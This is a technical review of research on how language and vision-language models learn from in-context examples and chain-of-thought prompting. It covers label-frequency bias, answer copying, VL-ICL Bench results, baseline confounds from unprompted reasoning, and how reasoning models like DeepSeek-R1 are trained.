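When the examples were similar to the test item, the vote classified images about as accurately as the model did. Making all labels equally common among the examples lowered the accuracy of both. This suggests that the model relied on how often each label appeared, but doesn't prove it, since the model and the vote could have been right about different images. On visual questions and captions, the vote did worse than the model, so voting can't explain those results.

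The researchers also checked whether the model repeated the last example's answer. They placed the most similar example last and left out yes-or-no answers, which often match by chance. The model's reply matched that answer exactly in 12% of visual questions. For captions, the share fell from 24% with four examples to 4% with 32. Exact matches were extremely rare when the examples were chosen at random.

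A match isn't necessarily a mistake, because similar questions often have the same answer. The researchers reversed the order of the examples to separate the effect of position from that of similarity. The model then repeated the last answer less often, but it still repeated recent answers more than those of the most similar examples, so position mattered. The researchers didn't test whether changing an example's answer changed the model's reply, so the 12% doesn't measure how often copying caused an error.

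*From Copying to Composition* (2026) measures copying more directly, though only in text. Its prompts set an answer copied from an example against the correct one, and it calculates:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))

A value of 0.5 means the model assigns the two equal probability. Pythia-12B, an older model, scored 0.80, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.86. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B favored the correct answer. Copying therefore varies across language models, and finding it in a 2023 model is weak evidence that a current one copies too.

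### When the examples differ from the test

A user's examples rarely match the new pictures exactly. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (CVPR 2025), tested GPT-4 and Gemini with three kinds of mismatch.

Examples from a different domain than the test pictures, that is, a different setting or style, still raised accuracy well above the level without examples. They did almost as well as examples from the same domain.

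**Labels.** The researchers used eight examples from two categories, varying the split from 1:7 to 7:1 and keeping the test pictures the same. Accuracy was lower than with a 4:4 split in 22 of 24 cases, and the average change across all 24 was a drop of about 6 points. On one set of lung scans, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 44.5% with a 1:7 split. A preference for the more common label would produce losses like these. But a more uneven split didn't always lower accuracy further, and on another dataset, GPT-4 improved by 3 to 4 points with two of the uneven splits.

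**Misleading associations.** Suppose the examples are photographs of cats and drawings of dogs, while the test contains drawings of cats and photographs of dogs. A model that learned to tell the animals apart by style would get every test picture wrong. The table shows accuracy on two datasets of this kind, one of colored handwritten digits and one of objects in different artistic styles.

| Examples | GPT-4: digits | GPT-4: objects | Gemini: digits | Gemini: objects |
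|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 85.0% | 46.9% | 93.9% |
| Two | 49.0% | 73.0% | 64.1% | 91.9% |
| Four | 78.4% | 93.0% | 56.3% | 94.0% |
| Eight | 80.3% | 97.0% | 58.3% | 86.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading associations can seriously reduce the value of examples. GPT-4's scores with two examples support this, but they mostly recovered as it saw more examples with the same misleading association. If GPT-4 had been learning the association, more examples should have lowered its scores. Two examples may have been too few for GPT-4 to tell which difference mattered.

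These experiments also show that examples can help when the question is already clear. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, eight well-matched examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64.2% to 92.7%. The examples may have helped by showing the model what the categories look like in these photographs.

### VL-ICL Bench: tasks where examples can help

Zong and colleagues built VL-ICL Bench because ordinary visual questions are a poor test of learning from examples. Four of its ten tasks require a model to generate a picture, and the other six require a text answer. The table shows three models' accuracy on the text tasks without examples and with the number of examples that worked best.

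| Task | What the model must do | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | GPT-4V | LLaVA-Next-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | Name an object with a made-up word | 0% → 98.7% | 0% → 78.0% | 0% → 37.2% |
| Matching | Say with a made-up word whether two pictures show the same kind of object | 0% → 70.3% | 0% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Unknown operator | Solve problems such as 2 ? 7 | 33.3% → 75.6% | 24.0% → 92.0% | 10.6% → 10.6% |
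| Unknown operator, two pictures | Solve the same problems with each number in its own picture | 38.3% → 47.8% | 36.0% → 74.0% | 13.9% → 13.9% |
| Counting | Work out that the task is to count objects with a given property | 0.5% → 42.3% | 6.0% → 42.0% | 0% → 25.2% |
| Reading | Copy the text inside a red box | 48.5% → 51.7% | 39.3% → 50.0% | 24.7% → 24.7% |

Examples helped most with the invented names and least with reading. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of task, because in the reading task the model already had instructions to give the text in the red box.

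A model's score can rise from zero without the model learning the rule. Both tasks with made-up words have two possible answers, so a model that learned only the words and then guessed would score 50%. On matching, several models peaked at almost exactly 50%. LLaVA-OneVision's 70.3% is clearly above that level, while GPT-4V's 58.2% is only modestly above it.

The best scores also don't show whether examples hurt performance, because the best number of examples can be zero. Zong and colleagues therefore measured efficiency, the average gain across all example counts. It was negative for eight of 16 models on the operator task and for 11 on the version with two pictures. Accuracy often rose with the first few examples and then fell. LLaVA-Next-7B did worst on reading, with an efficiency of −23 points.

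One cause is the length of the prompt. In LLaVA-Next, each picture uses 576 tokens, so eight examples and a test picture need 9 × 576 = 5,184 tokens for the images alone, more than the 4,096 the model can handle. A method for extending this limit raised LLaVA-Next's best score on invented names from 37.2% to 51.0% but did not reduce its losses on reading. Model size also matters. On matching and the two-picture operator task, LLaVA-OneVision-72B improved with more examples, while the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions fell below chance.

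Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others. The researchers asked Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 to analyze how the questions and answers in the examples were related, then added this analysis to the prompt and asked for the answer. This differs from the usual instruction to reason because the models reasoned mainly about the examples.

### Examples that correct a wrong expectation

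A model asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock may answer "2" because it has learned that birds have two legs. Examples can help even when the question is clear, because they can make the model more likely to count the legs instead of relying on what it learned about peacocks.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 650 ordinary pictures and 510 that contradicted common expectations, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. The tasks covered counting, color, shape, direction and position. Wherever possible, the examples included each answer equally often, so a model couldn't do well just by repeating the most common answer.

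Sixteen examples raised overall accuracy in all five model families tested at about 30 billion parameters, with gains ranging from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.3 points for Qwen3.5-27B. In the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the unusual pictures and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, the two gains should have been similar.

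When given examples in a counting task, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 32.6 points on animals with unusual numbers of legs but lost 7.0 on normal animals. The examples included altered pictures, so they may have led the model to expect something odd as well as to look more carefully. Smaller models gained less, and shuffling the labels in their examples made little difference, which suggests that they hardly used the examples' content.

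### The same puzzles in text and in pictures

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) asked whether pictures make it harder for models to learn from examples. In each of their puzzles, one object differs from the rest in color and another differs in shape. The model has to name either the odd color or the odd shape, and only the examples show which. They tested two versions of the same puzzles, one with pictures and one with written descriptions.

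| Model | Text: no examples | Text: four examples | Pictures: no examples | Pictures: four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

Without examples, a model that can see both odd objects still has to guess which one to report, so it can score at most about 50%. Examples helped in both formats, but more in text. The gap was smaller in the larger model of each family.

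In some mistakes, the model used the wrong rule, such as naming a shape when the examples required a color. In others, it used the right kind of feature but named the wrong object. Both kinds of mistake were more common with pictures.

To find out where the process fails, Wang and Li traced attention through the network. In the middle layers, the answer in each example attended strongly to the correct odd object in its picture, even when the model got the test question wrong. The model therefore seems to have connected answers and pictures within the examples. But the last token of the test question barely attended to the examples until later layers, where the connection between their answers and pictures had become less clear. Wang and Li conclude that models often work out the rule but fail to apply it to the new picture.

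To test this account, they spread attention evenly over the image tokens. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 69.1% to 45.4%, about its level without examples. (The 69.1% comes from a slightly different comparison than the 63.6% in the table.) The same change reduced Gemma-3-27B's score to 0%, well below its level without examples, so it probably damaged more than the model's ability to use the examples.

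Their second intervention tried to repair the problem. In the later layers, they added the attention pattern from the middle layers to that of the test question:

new attention = original attention + λ × attention from the example's answer to its picture

The factor λ sets the strength of the change. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points. If the main problem is that models fail to apply the rule, this method does very little to fix it.

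*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) improved accuracy much more by training a small added component. With the component at the connection between the image encoder and the language model and in the early and middle layers, accuracy at learning a new rule from 16 examples rose from 39% to 91%. A component of the same size in the late layers didn't help. This supports the idea that the problem begins before the model forms its final answer, although the training may have taught the model a new skill instead of restoring one it already had.

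### Written reasoning separates the answer from the examples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of CoT* that chain-of-thought prompting made language models worse at working out rules from text examples. They tested 16 models on nine sets of pattern problems, such as transforming a grid of symbols or translating into an artificial language. The examples showed inputs and outputs without reasoning, and the model either answered directly or reasoned first.

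Direct answers were 5.1 percentage points more accurate on average, roughly 30% against 25%. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples from three to 15, the gap widened with more examples.

One possible reason is that reasoning puts hundreds of tokens between the examples and the model's answer, which may make it harder to continue the pattern. Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effect of this distance from that of the reasoning's content.

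In the first, the models wrote irrelevant text before answering. They recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down to one from numbers as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, except on a translation task, where models often refused the longer countdowns.

In the second experiment, the models first wrote their reasoning as usual. The researchers then moved that reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. The models still had the reasoning, but it no longer separated the examples from the answer. Accuracy improved substantially but stayed below that of ordinary direct answers.

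Distance is only part of the explanation. On two datasets, irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning, even when it was longer, so the content of the reasoning must also have misled the models. Other tests showed that the models were worse at stating the rule behind the examples than at applying a rule they had been told. On one artificial language, they stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their chain-of-thought answers were right. The models must have reached many of those correct answers by using a pattern they couldn't state.

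No one has shown that the distance effect is as large with pictures. Distance should matter most when only the examples define the task. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, which used clear spatial questions and no examples, neutral text before the answer changed accuracy very little. FewMMBench's questions were also clear on their own, so distance is probably not the main reason that written reasoning lowered scores there. Having models write irrelevant text before they answer VL-ICL Bench questions would test the effect more directly.

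### How to test for copying in a memory task

One explanation for the performance drops on KidGym's memory games is that models copy from the example. Showing this would require changing the example's answer while keeping the test scene the same.

In the Selection game, suppose the correct toy has label 0 and the other three toys have labels 1, 2 and 3. Researchers would run this scene several times, each time with a different label as the correct answer in the example. For each wrong label j, they would calculate:

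copying effect = P(model chooses j | example's answer is j) − P(model chooses j | example's answer is another label)

If the model ignores the example's label, the effect will be close to zero, however many mistakes the model makes. If copying causes the failures, the model's wrong choices will change with the example's answer. The experiment would need to assign letters to the possible actions at random, because a model could copy the letter instead of the label.

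The test scene could also include the item from the example, such as the sushi, under a different label. A model that chose the sushi would probably be answering from the wrong picture rather than copying a label. KidGym's ambiguous phrase "the first image" could cause this mistake.

A search found no such experiment on a memory task. Rostami comes closest. That study shuffles or reassigns the labels in the examples while keeping the pictures the same, and counts how often the model's answer matches the latest label. But the model only has to classify pictures, so it has nothing to remember from an earlier scene.

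The nearest test with a sequence of actions comes from robotics. *StellaVLA* (2026) presents a robot-control model trained to follow demonstrations. The model succeeded in 98.8% of trials with the correct demonstration, 62.4% with none and 44.9% with a demonstration of a different task. The wrong demonstration was clearly worse than none, but the researchers didn't count how many of the robot's wrong actions matched it.

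## Text-only experiments on models that reason without being asked

Most research on models that reason without being asked uses text-only language models. This research can show how the gain from a chain-of-thought prompt disappears when prompts are compared, but it can't measure that gain on questions that include images.

In the most detailed of these studies, Ariel and colleagues found that a commercial model scored 2.7 points higher with a chain-of-thought prompt than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give only the answer. Many models wrote out their reasoning even when asked for the answer alone, so their scores in that condition already reflected much of the benefit of chain-of-thought. Most comparisons with images also ask for the answer alone without forcing it, which makes their small gains hard to interpret.

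### Requested and forced answers

The 29 open-weight models in the main experiment have up to 35 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Ariel and colleagues repeated the experiment with six larger models and with Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, whose reasoning mode they switched off. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- **GSM8K:** 1,319 school mathematics problems.
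- **MATH-500:** competition mathematics, from which they used the 398 problems with numerical answers.
- **BIG-Bench Hard:** 25 kinds of task in logic and language.
- **HotpotQA:** 1,000 questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ran this benchmark last, to test what they had found on the others.

Each model answered every question in three ways. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step". The requested baseline asked for the final answer without any working. The forced baseline made the same request, but the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA.

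One problem asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When a Qwen3 model was asked for only the final answer, it first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then correctly answered 3/2, using 84 tokens. Its forced answer was 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. With chain-of-thought prompting, it reached 3/2 in 218 tokens.

Ariel and colleagues define w as the share of a model's requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens, the forced baseline's limit. On average, w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

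Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A language model judge checked 2,525 of the requested answers for any step that the question didn't already state. It found one in at most 1% of short answers, but in 68% of long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons without being asked.

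The wording of the request greatly affected w. On GSM8K, nearly every answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Requested accuracy rose with w in every model whose w changed substantially between wordings, while average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%. Because the models and questions were the same for every wording, this is strong evidence that unprompted reasoning raises the baseline.

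### How unasked reasoning hides a gain

On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. Short requested answers were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to those questions. The requested baseline is therefore roughly a mixture of the other two conditions:

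requested accuracy ≈ w × chain-of-thought accuracy + (1 − w) × forced accuracy

Subtracting both sides from chain-of-thought accuracy gives the correction that Ariel and colleagues propose:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w was 0.79 and the gain over forced answers was 16.0 points. The formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9, so the long answers account for most of the difference between the gain over forced answers and the gain over requested answers.

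The next table shows Qwen4-Max's results on a smaller sample of 100 questions from each benchmark. For HotpotQA, w counts answers longer than 64 tokens.

| Benchmark | Forced | Requested | Chain-of-thought | w | Gain over forced | Gain over requested | Predicted gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 76% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 76% | 15.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
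| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.9% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 39% | 16.2 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 63.9% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 1% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The formula is an approximation. It assumes that long requested answers are as accurate as full chain-of-thought answers, but on MATH-500 they were 9 points less accurate. It also assumes that reasoning helps equally on the questions a model answers at length and on the rest, but models wrote long answers more often when the question was hard.

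### The baseline can change which model gains more

Because w varies widely between models, a requested baseline shrinks their gains by different factors and can change how those gains rank. On each of the first three benchmarks, switching between the two baselines reversed which of two models gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs. Changing the prompt's format and general wording while keeping the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs.

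Some of the reversed pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order.

Four of the larger models show how this happens. These are their GSM8K results, with credit for correct answers in the wrong format:

| Model | Forced | Requested | Chain-of-thought | w | Gain over forced | Gain over requested | Predicted gain over requested |
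|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.5% | 56.4% | 95.1% | 41% | 60.6 | 38.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.2% | 40.2% | 97.0% | 0.3% | 45.8 | 56.8 | 45.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.2% | 56.5% | 96.8% | 0.3% | 40.6 | 40.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 69.2% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 10% | 27.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

Llama's gain over forced answers was the largest of the four models, but its gain over requested answers was smaller than Qwen's or Mistral's. Llama often reasoned even when asked for only the answer, while Qwen and Mistral almost never did.

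The forced baseline doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of written reasoning. Qwen's requested answers were nearly all short, so unasked reasoning can't explain why they were 11 points less accurate than its forced answers. Starting a model's reply for it can evidently change its accuracy in other ways.

Among the 29 smaller models, the correction reduced the number of pairs of models in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format.

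The choice of baseline also affects whether larger models appear to gain more from chain-of-thought, as Kojima and colleagues had reported. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series whose models differ mainly in size. On MATH-500, the gain over requested answers rose with size in seven series, but the gain over forced answers did so in only four. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain rose with size in six series over requested answers and in all eight over forced answers.

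Claims about which tasks benefit may be more reliable. According to *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and mostly the same datasets benefit when examples are added to the prompts. In Ariel and colleagues' BIG-Bench Hard results, symbolic tasks gained more than language tasks under both baselines, by 14.5 points over requested answers and 18.2 over forced ones.

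### Why the correction fails on HotpotQA

On HotpotQA, the correction didn't help. Switching baselines reversed the order of 84 of the 406 pairs, and 88 were in the wrong order after the correction.

Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a long answer often contains no reasoning. The judge found reasoning in only 20% of answers above 16 tokens. But a 64-token threshold missed 87% of the answers that did contain reasoning.

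The gains were also very small. Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy by 0.9 points compared with requested answers and lowered it by 1.3 points compared with forced ones. Multiplying by 1 − w can shrink a loss but cannot turn it into a gain.

Both problems could arise with images. A model may describe a photograph at length without reasoning about it, and written reasoning often raises or lowers accuracy on perception tasks by only a few points. Anyone who applied the formula to such tasks would first need to read a sample of the long answers.

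### Solved examples can stop a model from reasoning

Unrequested reasoning can also distort the measured effect of examples. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K problems before the question, each with its answer but no working. The examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when the researchers requested the answer, but raised accuracy by 2.87 points when they forced it.

The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%. Any help from the examples therefore came with the loss of most written reasoning under the requested baseline, whereas the forced baseline had no written reasoning to lose. The effect tended to change direction for the models whose w fell most.

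This could also explain part of the accuracy that the vision-language model LLaVA-CoT lost when Huang and colleagues gave it answer-only examples.

On BIG-Bench Hard, five examples raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring, but by only 1.4 points when correct answers in the wrong format also counted. Most of the gain under strict scoring came from better formatting, as it did for the base models on FewMMBench. A single figure for the effect of examples can therefore combine what the model learns about the task, what it learns about the format and how much the examples suppress its reasoning.

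### When worked examples become a distraction

Worked examples don't suppress reasoning in this way, but they can still lower accuracy. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on GSM8K: Mathstral-7B, trained specially for mathematical reasoning; Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with good reasoning scores; and Llama-3.1-8B, a general model without that specialization.

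Their baseline prompt was the problem alone, with no request for a short answer, so the models were free to reason. The comparison is therefore mostly between ways of prompting for reasoning, and we can't tell from it how much reasoning itself contributes. For each kind of example, the table gives the best score achieved with one to 16 examples.

| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With examples from the dataset | With examples the model wrote |
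|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" raised scores by 14.1 points for Llama but only 2.3 for Mathstral and Qwen, which is not much more than chance could produce on a test of this size. A problem that Pushkin and colleagues picked to show the contrast suggests why. Mathstral worked through it and gave the right answer. Llama started with a wrong answer, reached the right figure while explaining its answer, and then went back to a wrong one. The added sentence encourages a model to reason before answering.

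Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points but raised Llama's by 13. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show a model how to reason in steps, but they also require it to adopt their style, follow their format and process extra text. A model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

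The results with examples that the models wrote themselves fit this explanation. Those examples are already in the model's own style, and they barely lowered Mathstral's performance. But the dataset's solutions may differ in more than style. If they are shorter or skip more steps, a model that imitated them would also reason less thoroughly. Testing this would require examples in the same style with different amounts of detail.

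The paper overstates how much dataset examples lower Qwen's accuracy. Its text gives 83.4% as the best score with these examples, but its results include 87.6% with four of them, only 1 point below the score when the prompt contained just the problem. Most of the lower scores come from prompts that also included instructions for formatting the answer. Those instructions reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 points, which is some evidence that formatting demands can interfere with a model's reasoning.

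The scoring method had an even larger effect. With one example and no format instructions, Qwen scored 3.0% when software searched for the dataset's answer marker. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers prompted the model to restate its answer as a number. With 16 examples, the marker-based score rose to 81.1%, mainly because Qwen had started using the marker rather than because it had learned to solve the problems better.

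### Strong models gain little from worked examples

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of models, tested on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so the experiments measure the effect of adding worked examples to a chain-of-thought prompt. They don't compare chain-of-thought prompting with asking for a direct answer.

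Including examples in the prompt first appeared to help on GSM8K. But the standard scoring software took the last number in a reply as the answer, even when the model had put its answer in a box earlier. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected this, prompts without examples scored highest.

They then tried eight examples chosen by several methods. For recent, capable models, accuracy was usually about the same as without examples, or lower. Examples clearly helped some small or older models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, which may not be able to produce good steps on their own. Example solutions written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the traditional examples but rarely beat a prompt without examples.

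Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore the examples. When they replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX", accuracy usually changed little. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave little attention to the examples while it wrote its answers.

Their own error counts show that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 mistakes without examples and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 of the same questions both times. The examples therefore affected which questions the model got right, even though its accuracy barely changed.

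Models trained to reason also differ in how they respond to prompts. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven model configurations on four text benchmarks and found that the prompt changed their ranking. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest overall score, 77.6%, with a zero-shot prompt. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 75.8% with few-shot chain-of-thought.

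Some of their chain-of-thought results need careful interpretation. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the prompts that asked for reasoning also told the model to output only the answer. Responses labeled "chain-of-thought" may therefore contain no reasoning, and models may also include reasoning when asked for a direct answer.

### A built-in reasoning mode compared with a prompt

Ariel and colleagues also switched on the built-in reasoning mode of eight models. Three often ran out of tokens before finishing. For the other five, the reasoning mode and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt gave almost the same average accuracy on GSM8K, about 95%. On the harder MATH-500, the reasoning mode averaged 97%, compared with 89% for the prompt.

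The length limit was 30,720 tokens for the built-in mode and 3,072 for the prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of length. The results still suggest that a simple prompt can replace the built-in mode on easy problems, while harder ones benefit from longer reasoning, better-trained reasoning or both.

### Two readings of a small gain

If a chain-of-thought prompt improves accuracy only slightly, the model may not need written reasoning, or it may write out its reasoning without being asked. In the first case, users can ask for short answers and save time and money. In the second, they can leave out the instruction to reason, but accuracy will fall if something else makes the answers short, such as a length limit or answer-only examples.

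A model can have little need of written steps and also reason without being asked. On GSM8K, Qwen4-Max got 90.2% right even with forced answers, against 25.9% for the median of the 29 smaller models. Some of that may be memory, since GSM8K has been public for years, but the model clearly did not need written steps much. Written reasoning added only 6.1 points over forced answers, and unasked reasoning reduced the measured gain to 1.4. On MATH-500, written reasoning raised accuracy by 15.0 points, but most of that was missing from the measured gain because the model reasoned unasked.

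Whether a study with images can tell the two readings apart depends on how it obtained its direct answers:

| Study | How it obtained a direct answer | Could the model reason in writing first? |
|---|---|---|
| KidGym | Told the model to give only a letter | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Told the model to answer directly | Yes |
| Dogan and colleagues, FewMMBench perplexity scores | Compared the probabilities of the options | No, but they have no such scores for chain-of-thought |
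| Zhang, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* | Wrote the start of the final answer and compared the option letters | No |

KidGym's results therefore fit both readings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also for o3, whose hidden reasoning adds a complication. The small gains that Jin and colleagues found fit both readings too. The direct replies printed in their appendix are short, which suggests that unasked reasoning was uncommon, but a few chosen examples can't show how common it was. Researchers who kept their models' replies could calculate w from the replies' lengths without rerunning the experiments.

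Near-zero differences are the hardest to interpret. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.3% when answering directly and 85.7% with chain-of-thought. The paper also tracks the probability of the answer as the model writes. On one chart question, that probability rose gradually for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the answer wasn't fixed before the reasoning began. Tracking this probability over a whole benchmark could help show when written steps are unnecessary.

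Forced answers give firmer evidence. In Zhang's study of spatial questions, for example, unasked reasoning can't have hidden a gain.

Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, also allowed no reasoning in their direct answers. They took the option letter to which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the highest probability. On ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions with and without images, the model scored 80.8% this way and 75.2% when it reasoned first. On the 2,017 questions with images, the scores were 83.5% and 80.6%.

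Much of that loss comes from replies with no readable answer, which counted as wrong. Without them, the chain-of-thought score would be about 79% overall and 86% on questions with images, although the remaining questions may be easier. The effect of reasoning is probably small, whether positive or negative. The first interpretation is better for this model and benchmark because the direct answers contained no reasoning.

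In the same experiment, Li and colleagues added "Let me think step by step" but still read the option letter immediately, and accuracy fell to 45.5%. When they shuffled the options, the model chose the first one about 94% of the time, whatever it contained. The prompt called for an explanation, so the next token was no longer a reliable measure of the model's answer. A study that scored its chain-of-thought condition this way would report a large drop in accuracy without having let the model reason.

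Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, also combined a reasoning instruction with a forced answer, but to find out when Qwen2.5-VL-32B uses the picture. They blocked attention to the image at different stages. Blocking it only after the model had begun its reply did not make direct answers to counting questions less accurate. The model had apparently drawn the necessary information from the picture while processing the question.

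When the model reasoned step by step, the same block lowered its accuracy. The drop disappeared when the model was still told to reason but had to open its reply with the answer, so the instruction alone hadn't caused it. Osaka and colleagues thus found that the model kept using the picture as it reasoned. However, even with the image available throughout, chain-of-thought was no more accurate than a direct answer on TallyQA, which asks how many of something a photograph shows.

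## Vision-language models trained to reason, and what their developers advise

A reasoning model already thinks step by step, so an instruction to do so is redundant. Switching the reasoning off is a much bigger change than leaving out the instruction. It greatly lowers accuracy on some mathematics and logic benchmarks, but usually makes little difference to reading text or counting objects.

A prompt can still affect how long a reasoning model works on a problem, and longer reasoning often improves its answers. Solved examples are riskier, since they lowered an early OpenAI reasoning model's scores on medical questions. DeepSeek-R1's developer advises against them, although they greatly improved DeepSeek-R1's performance on at least one task.

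### How rewards for correct answers produce reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of this training, though its model handles only text. DeepSeek-AI started with a base model and placed every problem in a template describing an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with each part in its own marked section. In this first stage, software gave the model one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the format, with no grading of the reasoning itself.

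For each problem, the model wrote 16 replies, and the software compared each reply's reward rᵢ with those of the whole group:

advantage of reply i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 replies follow the format and four are correct, each correct reply has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If replies that check their own steps are correct more often, the model will learn to check its steps, even though no reward is given for checking or length.

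During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies grew steadily longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps, often with the word "wait". This version, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained the final model, R1, in several stages, which included examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language.

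R1-Zero's training template already contained the chain-of-thought instruction that a user might add, so every training problem included it. The rewards improved the reasoning that followed the instruction.

The thinking versions of Qwen3-VL went through similar training with images as well as text. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, about half of the long reasoning texts used for fine-tuning came with images or video. The Qwen Team removed mathematics problems that another model could solve without seeing the picture.

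For reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team collected about 30,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects, all with answers that software could check. It discarded problems that a preliminary model got wrong in all 16 attempts and those that the model in training got right more than 90% of the time. The reason may be that when all of a model's replies to a problem earn the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. That follows from DeepSeek-AI's formula, but the Qwen Team used a different algorithm.

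The imitation stage used only text, yet the Qwen Team reports that it improved reasoning about images too. This suggests that these models gain some general skill at working through problems, which would help more with a geometry question than with reading a blurred sign.

### What a prompt can still change

In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on text-only medical exam questions. With a simple zero-shot prompt, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The older GPT-4 Turbo had reached 90.2% with Medprompt, a method that combines similar worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vote over several runs. A newer model could therefore do better without the elaborate prompt, but the 5.8-point gap doesn't measure what built-in reasoning adds, because the two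 models differ in more than their reasoning.

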